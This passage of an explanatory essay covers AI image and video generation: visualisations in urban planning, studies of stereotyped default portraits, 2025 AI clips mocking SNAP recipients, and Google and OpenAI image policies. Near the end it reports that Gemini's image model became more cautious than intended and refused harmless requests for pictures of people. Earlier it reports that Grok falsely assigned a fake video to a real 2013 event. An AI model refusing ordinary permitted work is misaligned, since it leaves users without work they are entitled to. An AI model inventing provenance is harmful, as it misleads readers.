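The expected rating is 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.0. The resident would also lose a parking space, which she values at 1.5 points, so the plan is worth 4.5 to her. That is slightly less than her current street, so she should oppose it.

If the planner shows her a single photorealistic image of the mature trees and she takes it as settled, she rates the plan 9 and supports it. Telling her about the parking lowers her rating only to 7.5, still well above 5, because the picture overstates the benefit.

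Showing all three outcomes brings her average to about 6.3 if she treats them as equally likely. She still supports the plan, because she has not heard about the parking. Her average falls to 4.5 only when she is also shown the odds of each outcome and the lost parking spaces. The variants also need to show different outcomes, not just different designs. *Green Infrastructure, Human Health, and Generative AI* (Sullivan, 2026) shows residents three AI versions of one apartment courtyard to comment on, one with open sight lines, one with shade and seating, and one with a play area. This helps residents choose a design, but all three versions show a design that succeeded, so residents do not see the risk of failure.

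A sketch commits the planner to less, so it suits a stage when nobody has chosen the trees or the paving. But the resident has to fill in the rest, and her rating could be anywhere from 4 to 9 depending on which street she pictures. If she pictures the bollards, she may reject a plan she would have liked with full funding and no loss of parking. In Dubey and colleagues' study, people were less able to imagine the outcome after seeing cartoons than after reading a short text.

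The planner would do best to use sketches while the layout is open, then photorealistic images of both the funded version and the likely cheaper one. Both images should show the street from the same viewpoint in the same ordinary weather, with the parking spaces that would be lost marked. Better still, residents could change the pictures themselves. *WeDesign* (2025) describes a workshop in Montreal where AI images made in real time helped people exchange ideas and refine designs, although the format had limits. *Creating visualizations using generative AI to guide decision-making in street designs* (2025) acknowledges that the effect of such tools on public participation is still poorly understood. A resident who has spent an hour perfecting a picture of her street may also become attached to a design that the budget can't cover.

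## AI-generated portraits of workers and social groups

A portrait of an imaginary accountant can affect what viewers think accountants in general are like. Someone who asks an image generator for "an accountant" gets a person with a sex, an age and an apparent race, although the request mentioned none of these. The features a generator produces when the user doesn't specify them are its defaults.

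### What generators draw by default

For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki used Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image generator, to make 10,000 photos of "a person". Software classified 47% of the faces as White, 33% as Black, 5% as Indian and 3% as Asian, and 65% as male. The researchers then generated 10,000 images for each of 32 occupations and eight descriptions, such as "winner" and "criminal".

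| Occupation requested | White | Black | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 81% | 3% | 9% |
| Doctor | 62% | 6% | 5% |
| Nurse | 64% | 24% | 99% |
| Janitor | 32% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Security guard | 7% | 88% | 0.1% |

Most faces for "winner", "beautiful" and "intelligent" looked White. Most for "criminal" and "poor" looked Black, and none for "terrorist" looked White. In a test on images of known race from the same generator, the race-classification software was right 88% of the time and did worst on Latino faces, so the racial shares are approximate.

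The generator drew White people less often, and men more often, than they appeared in a set of 88,714 faces from its training data. In that set, 63% of the faces were White and half were women. The comparison is loose, because the researchers selected those pictures with keywords that included both "man" and "woman".

Faces from the same group also looked alike. The researchers scored how similar each face was to the others of its race, with 1 meaning identical. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average score of 0.61, and White faces were the most varied. In a small sample that the researchers checked by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard.

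These figures are out of date, and later generators differ from Stable Diffusion XL and from one another. In the 2025 audit *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, human raters classified 400 pictures of senior hospital executives from each of three generators.

| Generator | Men | White |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (OpenAI) | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| Midjourney | 69.5% | 75.0% |
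| Imagen (Google) | 50.3% | 51.5% |

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that the wording of the request also affects how often generators draw women. The generators drew women less often than men for "competent person" but more often for "person" and "warm person", whereas Stable Diffusion XL drew men more often for "a person". The women also smiled more broadly and tilted their heads more than the men, so a generator can draw equal numbers of men and women and still stereotype them. Companies update their generators often, so even these newer figures may already be out of date.

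### Six portraits and a percentage

Skewed default portraits matter if they change what viewers believe about the group. In four preregistered studies published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, AlDahoul and colleagues asked Americans to look at six AI-generated portraits, describe each person's features and then estimate a percentage. Some participants saw stereotyped portraits from Stable Diffusion XL, while others saw more varied ones from versions of the model that the researchers had retrained.

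| Stereotyped set | Varied set | Question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | What percentage of chefs (or dietitians, or journalists) in the US are White? |
| Six men | Three men and three women | What percentage of accountants (or mathematicians, or tailors) in the US are men? |
| Six bearded Middle Eastern men | Middle Eastern men with varying facial hair | What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? |
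| Six Middle Eastern women with head coverings | Three with head coverings and three without | What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? |

For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any portraits. Compared with their answers, the varied portraits lowered the estimates in all four studies. The stereotyped portraits raised them in three. In the other, the study with six White people, the difference could be due to chance.

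AlDahoul and colleagues call the higher estimates more biased and the lower ones less biased, but they compared the estimates with those of people who saw no portraits, not with the true percentages. Most American dietitians are probably White, so a viewer who relied on a set of portraits with one White person in six could end up with a less accurate estimate. The experiments show that portraits shift estimates toward what they depict, which can make the estimates more or less accurate.

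Participants could probably guess what the study was about, because they described the facial hair of six bearded men and were then asked how many such men have beards.

### "AI-generated" or "by an artist"

Some participants read that AI had generated the portraits, and others read that an artist had produced them. The two groups' estimates did not differ reliably for either kind of portrait. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the content of the images drives the effect, whatever their source.

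This null result doesn't show that an AI label has no effect, because viewers given either description know the picture was invented. Six accountants invented by an artist are no better a sample of the profession than six invented by an AI generator. To test whether the label helps, the researchers needed a group who believed they were looking at photographs of real accountants. If that group's estimates had moved further, it would have shown that both descriptions reduced the pictures' influence.

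The studies may also have been too small to detect the effect of labels. AlDahoul and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but labels usually have smaller effects. Wittenberg and colleagues' "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in false posts by 0.14. Even with 135 people per group, an experiment would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five.

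### Who looks like a financial manager

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. Glickman and Sharot told viewers that the portraits were synthetic.

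On each of 100 trials, participants saw real photographs of six people, one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then learned that they would see AI-generated images of financial managers, read a short explanation of Stable Diffusion, and viewed the portraits three at a time for 1.5 seconds per set. The others viewed abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

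| Share of choices that went to the White man | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI portraits | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two changes differ by about seven percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), or 0.46 standard deviations. The experiment had only 100 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller, but Glickman and Sharot found the same pattern in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

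The effect therefore occurred even though the researchers had disclosed where the images came from. No group saw the portraits without that disclosure, so the experiment can't show whether it weakened the effect. Participants also did the same task before and after seeing the portraits, which may have suggested to them that the researchers expected their answers to change. The control group doesn't rule this out, because it saw fractals, which would not suggest that.

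Telling people that something came from AI can even make it more influential. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a second opinion from an AI. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI, and 17% of the time if the researchers had told them it was another person. Participants may have assumed that an AI would be better at the task. The result may not apply to image generators, because participants were responding to an AI's judgement and not to a portrait it had made.

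### Evidence against a large effect

Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found much less. Their 1,881 American participants thought they were evaluating a prototype image generator, so they too knew the pictures were synthetic. In the first of three studies, participants chose 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, from a menu and saw four pictures of each from Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers controlled how many of the pictures showed women. A comparison group saw only pictures of objects such as books and phones.

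Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. If someone sorts faster when words for men share a key with words such as "genius", the researchers infer that the person associates men with brilliance.

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen that association. Compared with pictures of objects, pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened it by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study and by 0.13 in the second, though the second result could be due to chance. In the third study, the association was slightly stronger, by 0.08, after pictures that reversed the stereotype. The average weakening across the three studies is about 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, so any effect is probably small.

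These results don't contradict the other two experiments, because a viewer could raise their estimate of how many physicists are men without associating men more strongly with genius. Sim and colleagues also suggest that this association was already so strong that a brief look at more stereotyped pictures couldn't strengthen it much.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested the influence of text. Their 782 participants chose character traits to describe strangers from photographs of their faces, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Stereotyped suggestions made their choices more stereotyped, while counter-stereotyped suggestions had less influence but still reversed the usual pattern. Suggested answers influence choices more directly than portraits do, so we would expect them to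 have larger effects.

### Eighteen men in twenty portraits

A label works best when an image gives false information, as John Carter's confession video did. A portrait of an imaginary male accountant isn't false in this way, because many accountants are men and some look much like him. But viewers who see many such portraits form an impression of how common male accountants are, and that impression can be wrong even when each portrait is plausible on its own.

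Suppose a viewer has little idea how many surveyors are men. She guesses half, and holds that guess about as firmly as if she had met ten surveyors, five of them men. She then sees 20 AI-generated portraits of surveyors, 18 of them men. Let *w* be the weight she gives each portrait, where 1 means that it counts as much as meeting a real surveyor and 0 means that it counts for nothing. Her new estimate of the share of men is:

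$$\text{estimate} = \frac{5 + 18w}{10 + 20w}$$

| Weight of each portrait (*w*) | Estimated share of men |
|---|---|
| 1 (as good as meeting a surveyor) | 77% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0 (worthless as evidence) | 50% |

Now suppose every portrait is labeled "AI-generated". She learns from the labels that none of the 20 people exist. To get back to 50%, she also has to conclude that the proportion of men among the portraits is not evidence about real surveyors, and the labels don't state that. She may not be counting the men deliberately either. If she judges by how easily a male surveyor comes to mind, as the availability heuristic implies, she has no count to correct, and the portraits have still given her a clearer image of a male surveyor.

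Giving these portraits no weight as evidence is probably too strict. Generators learn from pictures of real people, so their output gives some indication of who does a job, though it usually exaggerates the real imbalance. Sim and colleagues report that women are 20.3% of American software developers, but software identified women in only 2% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of developers. A viewer who knew nothing about the job would rightly conclude from these pictures that most developers are men, but would greatly underestimate the share of women.

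A more useful notice would describe the whole set of portraits, for example "This generator draws men in 9 of 10 portraits of surveyors; the real figure is 6 in 10." The viewer could then replace the proportion she has absorbed with the real one. But such a notice only works where the portraits appear together. There is nowhere to put it if she sees one in an advertisement and another days later in a slide presentation. Changing the generator's default would correct the proportion of men wherever the portraits are used.

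### A label on one person's portrait

An AI label means something different when the portrait shows a real person. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Remini, an app that learns from several photos of someone and generates new professional-looking portraits. In December 2023 they showed 817 American adults three profile pictures each, either AI portraits or professional photographs of the same people. The researchers assigned captions regardless of how each picture was made. The captions either said that an AI tool had made the picture from real photos of the person or credited a photography company.

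Participants rated the quality of the AI portraits 0.21 points higher than that of the photographs on a seven-point scale. The AI caption lowered rated quality by 0.15 points for both AI portraits and photographs. It changed ratings of how trustworthy the person looked by only −0.05 points on a nine-point scale, with an interval from about −0.27 to 0.17. Unlike AlDahoul and colleagues' comparison, this one is precise enough to rule out all but a small effect, since 0.27 points is about 0.15 standard deviations.

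Long and colleagues explain that viewers use a label about how a picture was made to judge the picture, and the face to judge the person. This is reasonable in their experiment, because the caption said the AI had worked from real photos, so the face still belonged to a real person. The quality rating also included whether the picture was "an accurate representation of the person", which explains part of the drop without any general dislike of AI.

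The average may hide opposite reactions. Participants who said they knew little about AI rated both the picture and the person lower when they saw the AI caption, while those who said they knew a lot tended to rate them higher. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked about knowledge of AI only after the ratings.

### Photographs in image search

The same problem exists without AI. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had people classify the faces by sex. To measure the same associations in text, the researchers used software trained on more than 100 billion words of news to measure how often each category appears near words for women or men.

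Each category received a score from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). For 685 occupations, the scores could also be compared with American employment figures. The average was 0.15 in Google Images (about 58% men), 0.08 in the employment figures (about 54% men) and 0 in the news text.

Images exaggerated the male majority, and text understated it by a similar amount. The comparison is rough because the text scores come from patterns in language rather than counts of people, and it does not show that text is more accurate. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that a sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" can leave the doctor's sex open, whereas a picture of a doctor can't.

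Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans use Google to find either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations. After each search, participants rated which sex they associated with the occupation. Those who searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who searched for text. The researchers call this amplified bias, but their main measure was the strength of the association, whichever sex it favoured, so someone who correctly learned from the pictures that most nurses are women would also score higher.

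Many of these pictures were real photographs, so an AI label would have been false, and a label confirming that a camera took them would only have made them more persuasive. The skew affects age as well as the number of men and women. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* reports that an analysis of 1.4 million online images found women shown as younger than men across occupations and social roles. The same researchers had ChatGPT write and rate about 35,000 résumés. The résumés it wrote for women described slightly younger and less experienced people, and it rated older men as better candidates.

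### Choosing from what the generator offers

A person usually chooses which generated image an audience sees, and that person could in principle correct the generator's skew. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, found that ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva all tended to offer stereotyped images. They then tested how people choose among such images in five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. The more stereotyped images people had to choose from, the more likely they were to choose one.

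Gao and colleagues found that making people aware of the stereotyping did not make them choose fewer stereotyped images when the stereotype seemed harmless, though it could prompt them to correct themselves when it seemed harmful. A picture of a male surveyor seems harmless, and so would each of the 18 men in the example. People are most likely to intervene when they see a single offensive picture, such as an invented scene that insults a group, and least likely to notice a skew that appears only across the whole set.

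Even a user who wants to correct the skew may have little chance to. Suppose a generator shows men in 90% of its portraits of surveyors and offers four portraits at a time. All four will be men about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so a user who picks a woman whenever one appears will still end up with a man that often, unless she runs the request again or asks for a woman.

### Accurate or balanced defaults

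When Sim and colleagues asked people which policy they would prefer for pictures of occupations, 44% wanted the real proportions of men and women, 32% wanted equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted the stereotype reversed, although only reversed pictures had weakened the association between men and brilliance in any of the three studies. A 2026 survey, *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, also found a preference for realism.

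If an image generator's default portraits matched the real proportions of men and women in each job, they would not mislead viewers about who does that job. They would also show fewer women than men in jobs where women are a minority, and some people object to that even when the numbers are accurate. Showing equal numbers of men and women would make every job look open to both sexes, but viewers who learned from the portraits would overestimate how many software developers are women. Google and OpenAI have both had to choose a default for their own generators.

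Companies would also find it hard to satisfy a preference for realism by asking users what looks right. The 2026 survey recorded both the share of women that participants thought appropriate in AI images and the share they believed was real. If portraits shift people's estimates, as AlDahoul and colleagues found, someone who has seen skewed pictures for years may think a skewed default is accurate. A company that wants its portraits to match a profession would do better to use employment statistics, and to choose a country when the request doesn't specify one.

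## Invented welfare recipients in AI videos, 2025

In autumn 2025, people used AI video generators to deliberately stereotype food-stamp recipients. Their clips showed invented recipients, mostly Black women, shouting at shop staff, stealing, or boasting about living off the state. By contrast, the skew in AI portraits of surveyors or doctors comes from a generator's defaults, so people can spread it without meaning to.

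The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), popularly called food stamps, helps about 42 million Americans buy food with a payment card called EBT. A federal government shutdown began on 1 October, and SNAP payments were due to stop on 1 November. The clips spread in the days around that date.

### The clips and their makers

The best-known clip lasts 15 seconds. A reporter holding a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviews a woman on a pavement, who says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP Food* (Duke, 2025), a fact-check published by Lead Stories, traced the clip to the TikTok channel what.if1411, which posted it on 28 October. The post had an "AI-generated" tag and "#AI" in its caption. According to AfroTech, the clip's maker used Sora 2, a video generator OpenAI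 had released in September.

The benefit amount the woman claimed should have raised doubts. Lead Stories (2025) gives the maximum monthly benefit for a family of seven as $1,571, and the average is about $177 a person. At that average, she would need a household of 14 to get the amount she claimed.

Other accounts posted similar videos. The Root's *Racist AI Videos of Black Women Complaining About Their EBT Cards* quotes Jeremy Carrasco, who teaches people to spot AI videos. He found that @impossible_asmr1 had made eight unsuccessful posts, stopped for three months, and returned with Sora videos of Black women trying to use EBT cards in coffee shops or as identification at a police stop. Another account, @ai.viral_clips, tagged its video with the name of Google's Veo 3 generator and offered viewers a link to make one "just like this". According to Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over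 Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women*, one clip dated from July, before the shutdown, and users revived it when the news made it topical.

The most likely motive is money, since TikTok and other platforms pay some users based on views. The Atlanta clip had nearly 500,000 views on TikTok before it was deleted and more than 1.7 million in total. *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that several clips reached millions of views within days.

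### Who noticed the label

The New York Times used AI tools to sort more than 3,000 comments under a TikTok video that matches the Atlanta clip, and found that nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if it were real (*AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, republished in The Star, 2025). Hundreds called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms, and others attacked government assistance.

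That share may overstate how many people the clip fooled. Someone who knows the woman is invented can still write an angry comment about people like her, and it will look the same as a comment from someone who thinks she is real. Commenters are also a small and heated part of any audience. Even so, many people clearly took the interview as genuine despite the tag.

Many viewers never saw a disclaimer because users copied the Atlanta clip to other platforms without it. Sora puts a visible watermark on its videos and hidden data in the files, but several companies sell watermark removal, and ordinary editing can strip the data. 404 Media found an account posting Sora videos of immigration raids with text over the three places where the watermark appears.

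Even when a label stayed on a video, it didn't always help. A Sora clip from India, one of several AI videos that denigrate Muslims, appeared to show a man cooking biryani with gutter water. It had a watermark and its creator said it was made with AI, yet accounts on X and Facebook shared it as real. PolitiFact noticed in 2026 that people commenting on labelled AI videos of American soldiers didn't seem to realise the videos were fake.

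### Fox News and its correction

On the afternoon of 31 October, Fox News's website published a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". Fox quoted a mother who said taxpayers had a responsibility to look after her children, and a woman who complained about her "seven different baby daddies". A Fox contributor had called that woman's video "insane".

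By Sunday, Fox had rewritten the story under the headline "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral" and removed the contributor's remarks. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reproduces an editor's note in which Fox acknowledged covering some videos that appeared to be AI-generated without telling readers what they were. Blavity reported that Fox kept the original publication date. By December, Fox had taken the article down.

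Fox's rewrite changed the facts more than the argument. In *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, Wilkins complained that Fox still portrayed welfare recipients as spoiled and still quoted the line about taxpayers, while adding that the video seemed to be AI-generated.

That addition may itself have been wrong. According to HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*, one video linked in the story showed a real woman, and someone had edited out the context showing that her line about taxpayers was a joke. If this was the clip Fox quoted, the corrected story described a real person as probably synthetic. Journalists on both sides of the argument had trouble telling which women were real. Wilkins's own article also needed a correction about which clips were AI-generated, and Grocery Dive wrote only that "some or all" of Fox's videos appeared to be.

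### Sharing a known fake

Reporters recorded very little of what people said after learning that a clip was fake. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes the clearest case, a person who identified a video as fake and still urged others to share it because it supported their view of SNAP fraud. Amy Kremer had taken much the same position on the picture of the child in the boat after Hurricane Helene.

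HuffPost quotes other comments, such as "Free ride is over" under a clip in which a shop declines a Black woman's card. These comments don't show whether the videos shift belief in viewers who know they are synthetic, because nobody knows whether the commenters thought the clips were real.

Michael Huggins, of the racial justice organisation Color of Change, told Axios that even when people know a picture is false, it "still goes into their psyche". He may be right, but people who share a fake because it justifies their opinion are poor evidence for this, since they already held the opinion. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, made a related point on WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* (2025). He thinks videos that fit a story people want to believe don't have to be very good.

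Viewers were also hearing similar claims from real people. In the same week, a Fox host claimed without evidence that 20% of "illegals" received SNAP, according to Michigan Public's *As SNAP funding lapsed, a top official called the program 'corrupt'* (2025). Noncitizens, including legal residents, make up less than 5% of recipients. These other claims make it impossible to tell how much of any increase in Americans' hostility to SNAP that November came from the clips.

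### What "she is invented" refutes

A viewer of the Atlanta clip might believe several different things, and the news that the woman is invented settles only one of them.

| Belief | Does her being invented refute it? | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This woman sells her food stamps | Yes | None needed |
| Some recipients sell their food stamps | No, and it is true | Investigators confirm cases every year |
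| Recipients typically cheat | No | Confirmed fraud in about 14 of every 10,000 households; over 98% of recipients eligible |
| Most recipients are Black | No | 27% of adult recipients in 2020 |

Viewers who reply to a debunking with "but people do this" are correct, because the second belief is true if there is even one real example. SNAP has about 22 million households, so a rate of 14 in 10,000 means roughly 30,000 households with a confirmed case.

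The third belief is about frequency, and the same figure is strong evidence against it. Someone meeting recipient households at random would have to meet about 700 to expect one with confirmed fraud. The true rate must be higher because some fraud goes undetected, but even if it were ten times the confirmed rate, more than 98 in 100 households would be honest. An "AI-generated" label does not include this information.

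By Bayes' rule, learning that a clip is fake should only return a viewer to what she believed before she saw it. Suppose she already thinks it 60% likely that welfare cheating is common, and a clip she takes for real raises this to 75%. A perfectly effective label would bring her back to 60%. She would still think cheating is probably common, and a reporter who read her comments could easily conclude that the label had failed. Bringing her below 60% would take evidence about real recipients.

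Corrections also have to be accurate. HuffPost and Axios both told readers that most SNAP recipients are white, but HuffPost's own figures show that 44.6% of adult recipients were white in 2020, the largest group but not a majority. One commenter quoted by The Root went further and wrote that welfare is "100% white women". Black Americans are a minority of recipients but are more likely than white Americans to receive SNAP. A viewer who knows about this higher rate may dismiss a correction that seems to deny it.

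Chatbots can give synthetic videos a false origin. Schenk (2025), in *Fake Walmart SNAP EBT Glitch Video Does NOT Show Events In Louisiana*, examined an AI video of chaos in a supermarket after an EBT failure. Grok, the chatbot on X, had falsely claimed that it was filmed in 2013 in the Louisiana towns of Mansfield and Springhill. Shoppers did strip the shelves of Walmarts in those towns in October 2013, when a fault removed the spending limits on their cards. Showing that the video is fake doesn't disprove the real event it resembles.

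### Single cases and general beliefs

Media researchers use the term "exemplification" for the way individual cases shape people's sense of how common something is. An old example is the American "welfare queen," a phrase that goes back to Linda Taylor, a Chicago woman who cheated the government out of thousands of dollars in the 1970s and whom Ronald Reagan cited in campaign speeches. Taylor and her crimes were real, but her biographer Josh Levin thinks she left an "indelible, inaccurate impression" of people on public aid. A label giving the origin of a photograph of Taylor would not have corrected that impression.

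In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested how far such a case can mislead people who know it is unusual. Students read a vivid magazine portrait of a woman who had spent many years on welfare. Some also learned that she was typical, because recipients her age stayed on welfare for 15 years on average. Others learned that she was very unusual, because the average was two years and 90% left welfare within four.

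Both groups came away with a less favourable opinion of welfare recipients than students who had not read the portrait. Being told whether the woman was typical made no reliable difference. The students who learned that she was unusual had a reason not to generalise from her, as a label on an invented woman should also provide, but they generalised anyway. The portrait was of a real person, though, so it showed that one such woman existed.

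Franklin Gilliam's *The "Welfare Queen" Experiment* (1999) is closer to the 2025 clips. He showed people in Los Angeles a television news story about a fictional welfare recipient, Rhonda Germaine, who appeared as a Black woman in one version and a white woman in another. Gilliam reported that seeing the Black version lowered white viewers' support for welfare programmes and increased their stereotyping of Black people. The viewers didn't know she was invented, so this is evidence about undetected fakes.

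General beliefs are hard to dislodge partly because people phrase them without numbers, as in "welfare recipients cheat". Linguists call such sentences generics, and people treat "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" as true although about 99% of mosquitoes don't. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman studied generics about imaginary animals in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). People who were told that "lorches have purple feathers" assumed that nearly all lorches had them. But many also accepted the sentence when only 10% or 30% of lorches did, and they accepted sentences about dangerous features more readily.

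A person can accept "recipients cheat" because of a few cases and then act as if it described nearly all recipients. Pointing to an honest recipient doesn't refute the claim, since people who believe it never thought it held without exception. Learning that one cheat was invented doesn't refute it either, as long as another comes to mind. Replying with the rate of cheating at least forces the believer to say how many recipients they think cheat.

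### What an experiment would need

Two experiments on AI images come close to showing how a label affects viewers' beliefs about the group pictured, but neither isolates that effect. AlDahoul and colleagues' portraits of Middle Eastern women changed beliefs about the group, but no participants took them for photographs of real women. Höltervennhoff and colleagues compared posts with and without labels, including the one about migrants storming a hospital, but they asked participants whether the claim was true, not what they thought of migrants.

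A proper test would use four groups. One would see no clip, one the clip without a label, one the clip with a label, and one the labelled clip followed by the fraud figures. Everyone would then estimate how many recipients in 10,000 cheat, and say whether they support SNAP and how sure they are that the woman is invented. The first group would show how much of the hostility was already there, which is missing from the news reports.

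If the unlabelled clip moved opinion by 0.2 standard deviations and the label halved that shift, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect. They should also recruit people who start out sympathetic to SNAP, because the angriest commenters under the Atlanta clip, like the opponents of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, may already have been too hostile for a video to lower their opinion much further.

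### Poverty pictures with kind intentions

Charities have also used AI to make pictures of poor people, but to win sympathy for them, and some of the results repeat old stereotypes. For *Reflections Before the Storm* (2023), Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens asked Midjourney for pictures of Black African doctors treating suffering white children. Across more than 300 images, it drew the children as Black almost every time.

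In October 2025, days before the food-stamp clips spread, The Guardian reported that Alenichev had collected more than 100 AI images of extreme poverty that individuals and aid organisations had used in campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. He called the genre "poverty porn 2.0". Typical scenes included cracked earth and children with empty plates.

Aid organisations have decent reasons to use AI-generated pictures. A synthetic child can't suffer from having her face on a poster, and nobody has to ask a frightened family for consent. Plan International, a children's charity, said it had used AI in a campaign against child marriage to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls. Alenichev also gives a less flattering reason, that the pictures are cheap.

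Like the TikTok viewer, a donor who is told that the starving girl is synthetic gives up a belief about that girl but still believes that "African children are starving", a generalization that is true of some children but describes most of them poorly. The charity's message is usually sounder than the TikTok channel's, because the hunger it campaigns against is real. The stereotype is also older than the software, since photographers have long chosen the most wretched child in a village. Alenichev's work examines what the pictures show and doesn't measure what donors come to believe. The pictures might also do more good through donations than harm through the impression they leave.

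### The case for allowing such images

People also make videos that use food-stamp stereotypes without AI. In March 2025 a white woman in Michigan posted a skit in which officials cut her food stamps because of her BMW. Malashenko (2025) found in *SATIRE Skit Shows Michigan Woman Complaining She Is Forced To Sell BMW* that her account had a satire label and that she had already told her critics "none of that is real". Many viewers believed her anyway. Hardly anyone would ban her from acting out the scene, and it is not obvious why someone less able to perform it shouldn't generate it with AI.

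Invented scenes are also ordinary political speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in autumn 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI video of the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero, and Governor Gavin Newsom's account posted fake videos of Vice President JD Vance. Ordinary users on both sides also post invented scenes. Duke (2025), in *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real*, traced many clips of New York police confronting immigration agents to a single creator, and many of the originals had the Sora label. Those clips pleased opponents of the raids. A moderator allowed to remove invented scenes that insult a group would have to decide whether immigration agents count as a group.

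A ban on the content would also affect fiction and teaching. A film about Linda Taylor has to show a woman defrauding the welfare system, and a history teacher explaining the "welfare queen" may want pictures for students to analyse. Carrasco showed the clips to expose them, as did the news outlets that criticised them.

These arguments are good for a work with a known author and an audience that understands what it is watching. They are weaker for anonymous accounts that post many near-identical clips for money. They are weakest for the Atlanta clip, whose maker put the name of a real television station, Fox 5 Atlanta, on the microphone. That is a false statement about the station, and a platform could remove the clip for that reason without taking a position on how fiction may portray poor people.

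The clips set in shops and coffee bars didn't pose as news, so a rule against fake news footage would miss them. Platforms could still stop paying for them. Carrasco tried to shame the owner of one account by telling them it would never earn enough to justify the damage. The owner didn't answer, but deleted the video.

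## Image-generator rules at Google and OpenAI

A platform can remove a clip or stop paying for it only after someone has posted it. The generator's developer can act earlier by refusing a request or choosing what to draw when the request leaves something open. People made the food-stamp clips with video tools from OpenAI and Google, and both companies have also had to set rules for still images. Google withdrew its first attempt within three weeks.

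### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to Gemini, its chatbot app, in early February 2024. Users soon shared pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and many were angry that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on a Thursday, and senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

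Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed Gemini's image errors on two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to share one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

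If a generator shows people of different races whenever the user hasn't specified race, it will do so for a German soldier in 1943 as well as for football players. Suppose this is right for 95 of every 100 requests for people and wrong for the other five. The generator's average score would look good, but users would share the five mistakes. These numbers are hypothetical, because Google didn't publish how its tuning worked or how often it went wrong.

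The refusals were a separate problem from the historical pictures. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. A generator that treats any mention of race as a warning sign would refuse both, but Raghavan doesn't explain why the refusals seemed to affect requests for white people most. Together with the historical pictures, the refusals made it look as though Google had set out to remove white people, which Raghavan denied. Raghavan's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own failure and includes no measurements.

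The pause over-blocked far more than the faulty model had. To stop Gemini drawing Black Vikings, Google also stopped it drawing nurses.

### Fewer refusals in GPT-4o

In March 2025 OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and cut back on refusals at the same time. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained why in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that companies easily imagine the worst use of a tool but rarely count what people lose when a company bans something.

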